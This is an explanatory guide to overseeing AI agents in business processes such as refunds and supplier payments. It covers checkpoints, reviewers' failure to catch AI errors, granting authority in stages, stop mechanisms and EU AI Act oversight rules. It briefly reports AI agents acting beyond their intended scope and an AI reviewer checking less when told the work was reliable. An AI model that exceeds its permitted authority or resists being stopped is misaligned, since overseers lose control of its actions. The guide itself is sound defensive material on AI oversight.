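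1. Read the customer's message.
2. Find the item in the sales system.
3. Look up the return record.
4. Apply the refund policy.
5. Calculate the amount.
6. Send the money.
7. Enter the refund in the accounts.
8. Correct the stock count.
9. Update the customer's record.
10. Email the customer.

Clerks used to do all of this. A manager approved any refund above $200, and still does.

### How one mistake spreads

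A customer buys a $30 lamp and a $180 chair, and returns the lamp. In action 2, the agent picks the chair by mistake. It refunds $180, enters that amount in the accounts and adds a chair to the stock count, so another customer may order a chair that the shop doesn't have. Most of the later actions are correct for a chair, and none looks wrong on its own. The return record shows a lamp, which should have stopped the agent at action 3.

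Failed agents often follow this pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In most of the sample, the typical error entered about 18% of the way through the run, which would be the second action in a refund. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool noticed a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

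An AI model classified the runs. Among the runs that also had a human label, it placed the start of the error within one step of that label 59% of the time. The sample contains only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents fail.

Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan. Going back is also risky with refunds, because an agent returned to the moment before action 6 may pay again. Payment software can usually detect a repeated request, but an agent writes each request afresh, so the second may not match the first. The shop could instead have the payment system refuse any second refund for the same item, however the agent phrases the request.

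### Strengthening an existing safeguard

Strengthening a safeguard means making an existing control stricter or basing it on better information. This is appropriate when the control is in the right place but the company designed it for human mistakes. The $200 limit made sense when clerks rarely refunded the wrong item, but an agent that makes this mistake hundreds of times could cost the shop a lot of money even if every refund is below the limit.

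The shop could lower the limit to $50. If this raises approvals from 500 to 3,000 a month, at three minutes each, the manager's work grows from 25 hours to 150. Without extra time, the manager has 30 seconds per refund and may miss errors they would have caught under the old limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, although it offers a framework and no measurements.

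Giving reviewers better information may cost less than giving them more time. If the approval screen shows the returned item next to the refunded one, 30 seconds is probably enough to notice that one is a lamp and the other is a chair.

### How many AI mistakes people catch

Stronger safeguards and new checkpoints often depend on a person noticing that the AI is wrong. In recent experiments, people missed many mistakes and were often confident that they had not.

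Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

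One task resembled the refund example because its code had to add up approved, refunded and cancelled charges. Participants fixed the defect in that task 75% of the time, but only 8% of the time in another. A company therefore can't assume that human reviewers will catch defects at the same rate in every task.

Skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Participants who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. People also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

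An obvious failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed a check. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they fit the familiar worry that reviewers become less careful when an agent is nearly always right.

Experts can also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors (29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they rarely changed their own ratings, so a reviewer's doubts may have no effect unless the process makes them easy to act on.

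The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a reviewer can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the shop should expect too many approvals.

Evidence on how the number of cases affects people's review is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they checked less when rushed or after the AI had been right several times. This is a plausible account of how workload affects review, but it does not show how many more errors go undetected.

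People may do better at their own jobs than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four that did not. Those four all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine used online workers who had no stake in the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. A clerk who has to deal with the angry customer when a mistake gets through may well check more carefully than someone in a laboratory. The shop can test how carefully its clerks check by planting errors, as described earlier.

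### Adding a checkpoint

A checkpoint fits just before a step that can't be undone, if nobody already checks the work there. For refunds of up to $200, that is just before action 6, when the money is sent.

Suppose each of the ten actions succeeds 99% of the time and they fail independently. All ten succeed in 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 90.4%, of refunds, so nearly one refund in ten contains an error. A checkpoint after action 5 that catches and corrects 80% of the errors made so far raises the share to 94.2%:

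(0.951 + 0.8 × 0.049) × 0.951 = 0.942

Here 0.951 is the chance that five actions in a row succeed, and 0.049 is the chance that at least one of them fails.

The same checkpoint after action 10 gives 98.1%, because it covers all ten actions, but only if the shop can still undo the earlier ones. If it cannot get a payment back, a check at the end comes too late for any mistake in the first six actions.

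| Checkpoint | All ten right, if the shop can undo every action | All ten right, if it cannot undo the payment | Irreversible wrong payments per 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 90.4% | 585 |
| After action 5 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 197 |
| After action 10 | 98.1% | 93.4% | 585 |
| After both | 98.8% | 97.3% | 197 |

When the payment is final, the late check is slightly worse than the early one overall and leaves almost three times as many wrong payments. So a company should check before any action it cannot undo, even if a later check would cover more of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people need to supervise agents while they work because some wrong actions are costly or irreversible.

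Real failures are rarely independent. A confusing message may cause mistakes in several actions of the same refund. Errors would then cluster in fewer refunds, and more than 90.4% of refunds would have none. However, a checker might also miss the errors in the difficult refunds.

The 80% detection rate may also be too high. If a reviewer at the early checkpoint did only as well as the experts in *EduPanel*, 92.5% of refunds would have no errors, instead of 94.2%. Each month the reviewer would catch about 216 faulty refunds and hold up about 951 correct ones.

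Checking also takes time, and each further gain in detection takes more of it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If a checker needs *k* minutes on average to find an error that is present, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is:

1 − e<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup>

If *k* is 2 minutes, a checker needs 3.2 minutes to reach an 80% chance and 6.4 minutes to reach 96%. At 3.2 minutes each, checking 10,000 refunds a month would take more than 500 hours. The shop might therefore stop only large or unusual refunds for checking.

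A better AI agent will not necessarily mean fewer missed errors. In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the AI's error rate checks just enough to balance the time spent checking against the harm from a missed error. As the AI improves, the worker checks less, so the work gets faster, but the share of tasks with missed errors stays the same until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. For better AI to result in fewer wrong refunds, a shop would have to keep the amount of checking fixed or make the errors easier to find.

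### Making a check catch more

A reviewer who sees the agent's proposed refund before deciding is in the same position as a nurse who hears the expected dose before checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they make their own decision before seeing it. The AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, though they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone.

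In the shop, the reviewer would look at the sales and return records and enter a refund amount before seeing the agent's. This repeats much of the agent's work, so it makes most sense for large or disputed refunds.

Improving the display of an agent's work takes less effort, but it may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested how people check an agent's record of its actions in three user studies. With the usual step-by-step display, participants missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

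#### Automated tests

Ordinary software can check anything that has a definite answer. It can confirm that the refunded item matches the return, that the amount is no higher than the price paid, and that the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. These checks can run on every refund at little cost, and the first would have caught the error with the chair.

Checks also get people's attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants readily noticed defects that caused a check to fail, but the defects they missed had all passed the checks. Some participants may have taken a pass as a sign that the code was right. A shop should tell reviewers what its tests do not cover, such as whether the damage in a photograph was caused by delivery or by the customer's dog.

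#### Sampled review

A reviewer who checks a random 5% of refunds and finds 80% of the errors in that sample will catch only 4% of all errors. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to stop mistakes. It is much better for estimating how many there are. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about ten wrong ones. Sampling can also reveal kinds of error that no test covers.

Sampling works well alongside targeted review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It compared reviewing only the cases that AI flagged with a combined method, in which staff also did some ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI was worse at detecting errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with AI flags alone and 25 with the combined method. When the AI caught every error it could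 in principle detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combined method depended less on the AI because staff could find errors it had missed. These results are based on assumed detection rates, not a trial.

#### A second model

A second AI model can check every refund without tiring, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 96%. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still catch only 80%, and the shop pays for a second check that adds nothing. If the second misses half of the errors that the first misses, together they catch 90%.

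Combining different review systems can catch more errors than using one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A refund with no return record is also missing information, and a rule that blocks payment without that record is probably a better safeguard than another reader.

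Other evidence is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

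These results differ from Litvak's partly because the researchers combined the answers differently. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, whereas a majority vote discards anything that only one model flags. A shop can catch more errors by letting any one checker stop a refund, but this also causes more false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly flag 10% of correct refunds, independently of each other, together they will stop 19% of them.

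Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a second model helped most when its errors were least like the first model's. The gain was 10.0 points in the least similar pairing and 3.0 in the most similar one, but the models' family was a poor guide to how similar their errors would be. The paper tested only six combinations, so this is suggestive at best. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point adds little variety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a second judge that differed only in this way was worth about a tenth of an independent judge.

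AI reviewers can also check too little when they are told that the work is reliable. In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked figures in short business briefs that another AI had drafted. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none under the true rate. A shop that tells its checking model that the refund agent is highly reliable may get the same result.

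A company can choose a second checker by testing several candidates on the same planted errors and comparing which errors each one misses. The best choice may be a model that scores lower overall but catches errors the current checker misses.

### Redesigning the workflow

In the checkpoint table, the shop needs two checkpoints to get 97.3% of refunds entirely right when it can't undo a payment. It can reach the same figure with one if the agent drafts the account entry, the stock correction, the customer record and the email before making the payment. The checkpoint would come just before the payment and cover the other nine actions. Wrong payments would stay at 197 per 10,000, but the checker would also catch mistakes in the accounts and the stock count.

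Redesign is suitable when a check comes at the wrong point, or when the order of steps reflects how people used to do the work. Clerks may have paid first only because the payment screen opened first. Redesign usually costs more than the other two measures, because the shop has to change its software, retrain staff and run the new process while customers wait for their money. It can also remove an unofficial check, such as a clerk's habit of querying odd refunds.

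Another danger is that AI leaves people with only the hard cases. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which a chatbot handled the first part of the conversation and a person handled the second. The chatbot removed routine work, but it also filtered out customers who weren't interested. Less skilled workers became slower because the customers who reached them were harder to deal with. If the refund agent settles every simple case, the shop should expect its clerks to take longer on each remaining one.

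#### How many companies redesign work

The available figures come mainly from consultancy surveys, whose respondents describe their own organisations. *AI Job Redesign* summarises a Deloitte survey of 3,235 people in 24 countries, conducted in August and September 2025. It found that 30% of organisations were redesigning key processes around AI and 37% used AI with little or no change to their processes; 84% had not redesigned jobs around it. Deloitte sells advice on such changes. The survey is also more than a year old, and companies have since begun to use agents far more widely.

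Controls also appear to lag behind the use of AI agents. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* covers a survey of 1,754 senior leaders by EY and Oxford Economics. While 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve important decisions, only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. The survey linked such controls with reported savings, but this may be because well-run organisations are more likely to have both. EY also sells help with these controls.

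#### Whether redesign pays

Companies can benefit from AI without redesigning anything. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which AI assistance raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained the most. It also describes a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers in 66 organisations, where access to an AI assistant changed much less. Active users spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no wider change in how people divided their time between tasks.

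Adding AI to existing work can also disrupt it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that the best workers responded more slowly when they used AI, and that more of their customers immediately got in touch again. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that AI disrupted the workers' routine. This is a reason to look at how AI fits into the work, but it does not show that a new workflow would have done better.

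A second Alibaba experiment was closer to the refund example. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent in the chats it was eligible to handle and dealt with the others themselves. Alibaba paid them for the eligible chats whether they or the agent did the work, so they lost no money by letting the agent answer. The control group worked without the agent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the agent from that of the new division of work.

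*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect redesign to matter. In its model, a company lets AI do several consecutive steps and has a person check only the final result. The company gains more when the steps AI can do are next to each other than when human steps separate them. Better AI may save almost nothing until it is good enough for a whole chain, and then the best arrangement changes suddenly. A disappointing first year would therefore not prove that redesign was a mistake. But checking only at the end is dangerous when the chain includes a payment, as the refund example shows.

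In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan advise companies to redesign a small number of valuable workflows, because each takes substantial investment. Their case for redesign rests more on research across industries and strategic reasoning than on measured returns.

None of these field studies isolates the value of redesign, because none compares two groups that use the same AI, one with a changed workflow and one without. A company with enough refunds could run this test itself. It could randomly send half of them through the old order of steps and half through the new one, with the same agent and the same amount of checking, then compare the staff hours and the errors that the checks missed.

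## Giving AI more authority in stages

EY advises companies to expand AI's authority gradually, but Gaál does not report what the stages might be or when to move from one to the next. The company that pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month, described earlier, could use these five:

| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence for moving up | Sign for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | Decides on each invoice, but nobody acts on its answer and the clerks don't see it | It makes fewer errors than the clerks on the same invoices | None, as this is the lowest stage |
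| 2. Proposal | Suggests a decision, which a clerk accepts or changes | Fewer errors reach the manager, and clerks still catch planted errors | Clerks accept planted errors |
| 3. Action with approval | Pays the invoice and updates the accounts once the manager approves | Its error rate before the manager's corrections is low enough to do without the approval | It pays twice, or pays without approval |
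| 4. Sampled review | Pays at once, and staff check a random sample afterwards | Several months of samples meet the target, and staff have practised stopping it | Errors in the sample reach a number set in advance |
| 5. Alone within limits | Pays without routine review if the invoice is within fixed limits | Wider limits need new evidence for the new cases | It exceeds a limit, or an audit finds too many errors |

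In the shadow stage, the clerks' decisions are not a reliable standard for judging the AI. Clerks get 2% of invoices wrong, so even a perfect AI would disagree with them on 2%. Someone has to check each disagreement against the order and the delivery note. They should also check some invoices where the clerk and the AI agree, because both may have made the same mistake. If the AI is wrong on 10 of 1,000 invoices, its true error rate is probably no higher than 1.7%, which is good enough for it to start making proposals.

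Once clerks see the AI's proposals, a low rate of corrections is hard to interpret. The AI may be nearly always right, or the clerks may have begun to rely on it too much. The company can find out which by planting errors in some proposals and checking whether the clerks catch them.

Moving from stage 3 to stage 4 removes the manager's approval, so the AI has to meet the 0.4% target worked out earlier. The company should count the errors the AI makes before the manager corrects them, because the errors left afterwards mostly show how good the manager is at catching them.

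At stage 4, the company needs a rule for when to return to an earlier stage. For example, if staff check 500 payments a month and the error rate is 0.4%, they should find about two errors. They would find six or more by chance only about once in 60 months, so six is a reasonable signal. If the error rate jumped to 2%, staff would find six or more errors in a month 93% of the time. But if the rate only doubled, to 0.8%, they would find that many just 21% of the time, and the decline could go unnoticed for months. Combining three months of samples makes a doubled rate easier to spot, because it would produce about 12 errors instead of 6.

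The limits at stage 5 might restrict the AI to known suppliers whose bank details haven't changed, and cap both the size of each payment and the daily total. The daily cap matters most when something goes badly wrong. If it is $100,000 and staff would notice a fault within two days, the AI can't lose more than $200,000 before they notice.

An AI that exceeds its limits should go back a stage even if no harm results, because its authority was based on a record that did not cover that behavior. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen AI agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

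### How many cases a claim of accuracy needs

Suppose the AI handles *n* invoices and a careful check finds no errors. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 cases with no errors found, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. Supporting a rate of 0.4% or less takes about 750 such cases, and more if the check finds any errors.

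| Error rate to support | Cases needed with no errors | With 1 error | With 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 240 | 390 |
| 1% | 300 | 480 | 780 |
| 0.4% | 750 | 1,190 | 1,940 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,760 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 77,600 |

A test that allows no errors often rejects a good system. An AI with a true error rate of 0.1%, a quarter of the target rate, has only a 47% chance of processing 750 invoices without a mistake. If the company instead checks 1,940 invoices and allows up to three errors, the same AI has an 87% chance of passing, and an AI with a 0.4% error rate is no more likely to pass than before.

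The company has to set the number of cases and the number of permitted errors before it starts. Otherwise somebody will be tempted to restart the count after each mistake. An AI that errs exactly 0.4% of the time would need, on average, about 4,800 invoices to get 750 in a row without an error, which is only two weeks' work here.

The calculation also assumes that the check finds every error. If it finds 80%, the company needs about 940 clean cases to support the same claim. If it finds 44%, as experts did when they reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, the company needs about 1,700.

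Collecting even 750 cases can be impractical for a small business. A company with 200 invoices a month would need almost four months. It may do better to keep the approval step, or to give the AI authority only over actions that are easy to undo.

### Why a clean record can mislead

Even a properly collected record of 750 clean invoices provides little evidence about the rate of rare, expensive errors such as the $100,000 fraud described earlier. To support the claim that such errors affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices, the company would need 30,000 clean invoices, or three months of all its invoices.

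The company can learn faster by testing the dangerous cases separately. If 5% of invoices have new bank details, a random sample of 750 contains only about 38 of them, and the AI could handle all 38 correctly and still have an error rate of almost 8% on such invoices. The company could make up 300 fraudulent requests to change bank details and see whether the AI stops them. If it stops all 300, it probably misses no more than 1% of frauds like these. Real fraudsters may use methods that the test doesn't include.

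The 3/*n* rule also needs independent cases. If the 750 invoices come from ten suppliers, and the AI reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the company has really tested ten cases. The upper limit is then about 26%. (The rule gives 30%, as it is only approximate for small numbers.)

#### Changed inputs

An AI's error rate can rise because the work changes, even if the AI doesn't. Suppose it gets 0.2% of familiar invoices wrong and 5% of those with a new layout. When new layouts make up 2% of invoices, the overall error rate is about 0.3%, well within the target. If the company then buys a competitor with its own suppliers and the share of new layouts rises to 20%, the overall error rate rises to almost 1.2%.

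New currencies, tax rates and fraud methods can have the same effect. The company should therefore record which kinds of invoice it tested and send unfamiliar kinds back to an earlier stage. A sudden rise in the number of new suppliers is enough reason to do this, even before errors appear.

#### Model updates

A record of accuracy applies only to one version of the model, used with the same instructions and software. A new version may be better on average and still fail on invoices that the old one handled well. A company that rents a model may have little control over when the supplier replaces it.

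One solution is to keep the test invoices and their correct answers. The company can run a new version on them in an afternoon and examine every invoice where it does worse than the old one. The company should add recent invoices regularly, because a test set from two years ago will contain none of the new layouts. If the new version does as well as the old one, it could resume at sampled review with a larger sample. If it does worse, or if the supplier has also changed which systems the AI can use, the new version should start in the shadow stage while the old version or the clerks keep paying the invoices.

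Frequent model updates make it hard to show that an AI is extremely accurate. At 10,000 invoices a month, showing that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 cases would take two and a half years without a severe error. Few companies will keep the same model that long. For such errors, it is more realistic to rely on limits and human decisions than on the AI's record.

### Which decisions people should keep

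EY recommends keeping human review for higher-risk decisions but leaves companies to work out which decisions those are. A company can sort most decisions by asking how much harm a wrong one could do and whether anyone could undo it in time.

| Harm if wrong | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Choosing a cost code: the AI can act alone | Paying $90 to a regular supplier: sampled review, then alone up to a daily limit |
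| Serious | Suspending a supplier's account: action with approval | Paying $100,000 to new bank details: a person decides, and the AI only proposes |

The same AI can thus be at stage 5 for cost codes and at stage 2 for new bank details.

A decision may be easy to undo only for a limited time. A clerk can correct a supplier's bank details in seconds, but has to do it before the next payment run sends money to the wrong account. If nobody would check the change before then, the company should treat it as irreversible. It could make the change reversible again by waiting two days before the first payment to the new account.

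Small errors can add up to serious harm. If an AI pays 10,000 invoices a month and overpays each by $5 because it misreads a discount, the company loses $50,000 a month, although no single payment looks alarming. The harm to consider is therefore the total loss from repeating the mistake until somebody notices.

Using fixed rules in ordinary software to do the sorting is also safer than leaving it to the AI. An AI that misreads $90,000 as $90 will classify the invoice as low-risk and assign it the least review. A rule that compares the invoice with the original order doesn't depend on the AI's reading of the amount.

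### A stop mechanism that works

EY's third recommendation is that companies have a way to stop an automated process quickly, which they will probably need. In EY's December survey with Oxford Economics, 99% of organisations reported at least one problem or near miss with an AI agent in the past year that needed intervention or repair. The figure, from EY's *拥有互联AI智能体控制机制的组织更有可能报告更大的成本节约* (the Chinese version of the announcement), combines near misses with actual failures, so it does not show how many organisations suffered harm.

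#### Someone who may use it

A clerk or a supplier's bookkeeper is often the first to notice a fault, but the authority to stop the AI may lie with a director who is unavailable. Only half of technology firms let their ethics and governance leaders halt unsafe AI projects, according to an EY poll of 500 business leaders in the sector, reported by Quinn in *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?*. In the rest, other managers may have that authority, but a governance leader who has to ask permission can do little to stop an unsafe project.

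Anyone who works with the AI should be able to stop it without asking, and managers should not punish them for a false alarm, because stopping it needlessly does less harm than stopping it late. The company pays about 60 invoices an hour, so a false alarm that stops the AI for an hour delays about 60 payments, which few suppliers will notice. If the AI is getting every payment wrong at an average cost of $200, waiting an hour to stop it costs about $12,000. At night, when nobody is watching, software can stop the AI automatically, for instance when it tries to pay the same invoice twice.

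#### A safe state

Stopping the AI halfway through a job can cause new errors. If it stops after sending the money but before updating the accounts, the invoice still appears unpaid, and a clerk may pay it again. In a safe state, the company would send no new payments, its accounts would show every payment already sent, and the remaining invoices would be on a list for the clerks.

Stopping the AI should mean cutting off its access to the payment system. Telling it to stop is less reliable, because it may misread the instruction or finish its current batch first. If other AI agents use its output, they may have to stop too.

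Stopping an AI system is not always safe. Employees still need their wages if the payroll system stops, so the company needs people who can run payroll by hand. A company can easily lose this ability to do the work without AI. If it keeps only enough clerks to process 500 invoices a week and 2,500 arrive, a one-week stop leaves a backlog of 2,000, and managers will be under pressure to switch the AI back on before anyone has found the fault.

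#### A way to undo actions

To undo the AI's work, staff need a record of each action, including the data as it was before. They also need to know when the fault began, which may be days before anyone noticed. Some actions can be only partly remedied. The company can ask a supplier to return money or send a correction to an email, but neither fully reverses the original action. Sending payments once a day instead of immediately is an easy way to give clerks several hours to cancel them before they go out.

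#### Regular drills

A company needs to run drills to know whether all this works. A manager plants a fault, such as a test supplier whose invoices the AI pays twice, and times how long staff take to notice it, stop the AI, list the affected payments and correct them. If staff take three hours to notice the fault and another hour to stop the AI, a real fault of this kind could affect about 240 payments.

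The company learns the most from drills when the person who usually handles such problems is away. It should repeat them when staff or connected systems change, and before moving the AI to stage 4 or 5.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it (the deployer) to carry out.

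The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults.
- Remain aware that they may rely on its output too much.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

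For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate.

Apart from that case, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so sampled review could be compatible with it, provided that someone can still monitor, override and stop the system. But human approval of each decision may be the only suitable measure for a system whose mistakes seriously harm people.

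Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of over-reliance on AI, and that it divides responsibility for reducing over-reliance unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider could perhaps comply by giving a clear warning, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour, and the warning will do little for a reviewer who has 30 seconds per case.

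None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include screening job applicants.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A Hungarian employer that buys applicant-screening software in mid-2027 should therefore ask for a stop function in the contract. Software that only pays supplier invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk.

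AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a more detailed guideline on Article 14. It uses the Act's June 2024 text, so it predates the new timetable.

### What large US companies told EY

The September 2026 *EY AI Risk and Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) suggests that many companies have rules for AI but do not always follow them. EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued at more than $1 billion.

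| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Have a formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| Are piloting or deploying AI agents | 91% |
| Bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline | 47% |
| Have had an AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| Cannot detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems | 26% |

Roughly half of the companies with AI agents had not updated their governance to deal with the agents' risks. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, also reports that 47% of AI decision-makers know their organisation bypassed its processes to deploy AI faster.

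With 202 respondents, the 47% figure would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points even if EY had chosen them at random. The true share could well be higher, because executives describing their own companies may not hear about every shortcut, and some may prefer not to admit one. The survey did not cover small businesses or companies outside the United States.

For a company that wants to introduce AI in stages, the 47% is the most worrying figure. A requirement for 1,940 checked invoices is useless if a manager can waive it when a deadline approaches. The person who decides whether the AI gets more authority should therefore not be the one who has promised a launch date. Some projects may not reach that person. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), based on an earlier poll of technology leaders, reports that 52% of department-level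 AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight.

The September survey also found that formal assurance reviews of AI systems, done before or during use, uncovered problems at 92% of the organisations that carried them out. Neely adds that these reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells assurance, so it benefits from this result, and the published figures don't show how serious the problems were. Still, a company whose reviews have never delayed a move to the next stage should plant a few faults and see whether the reviewers find them.
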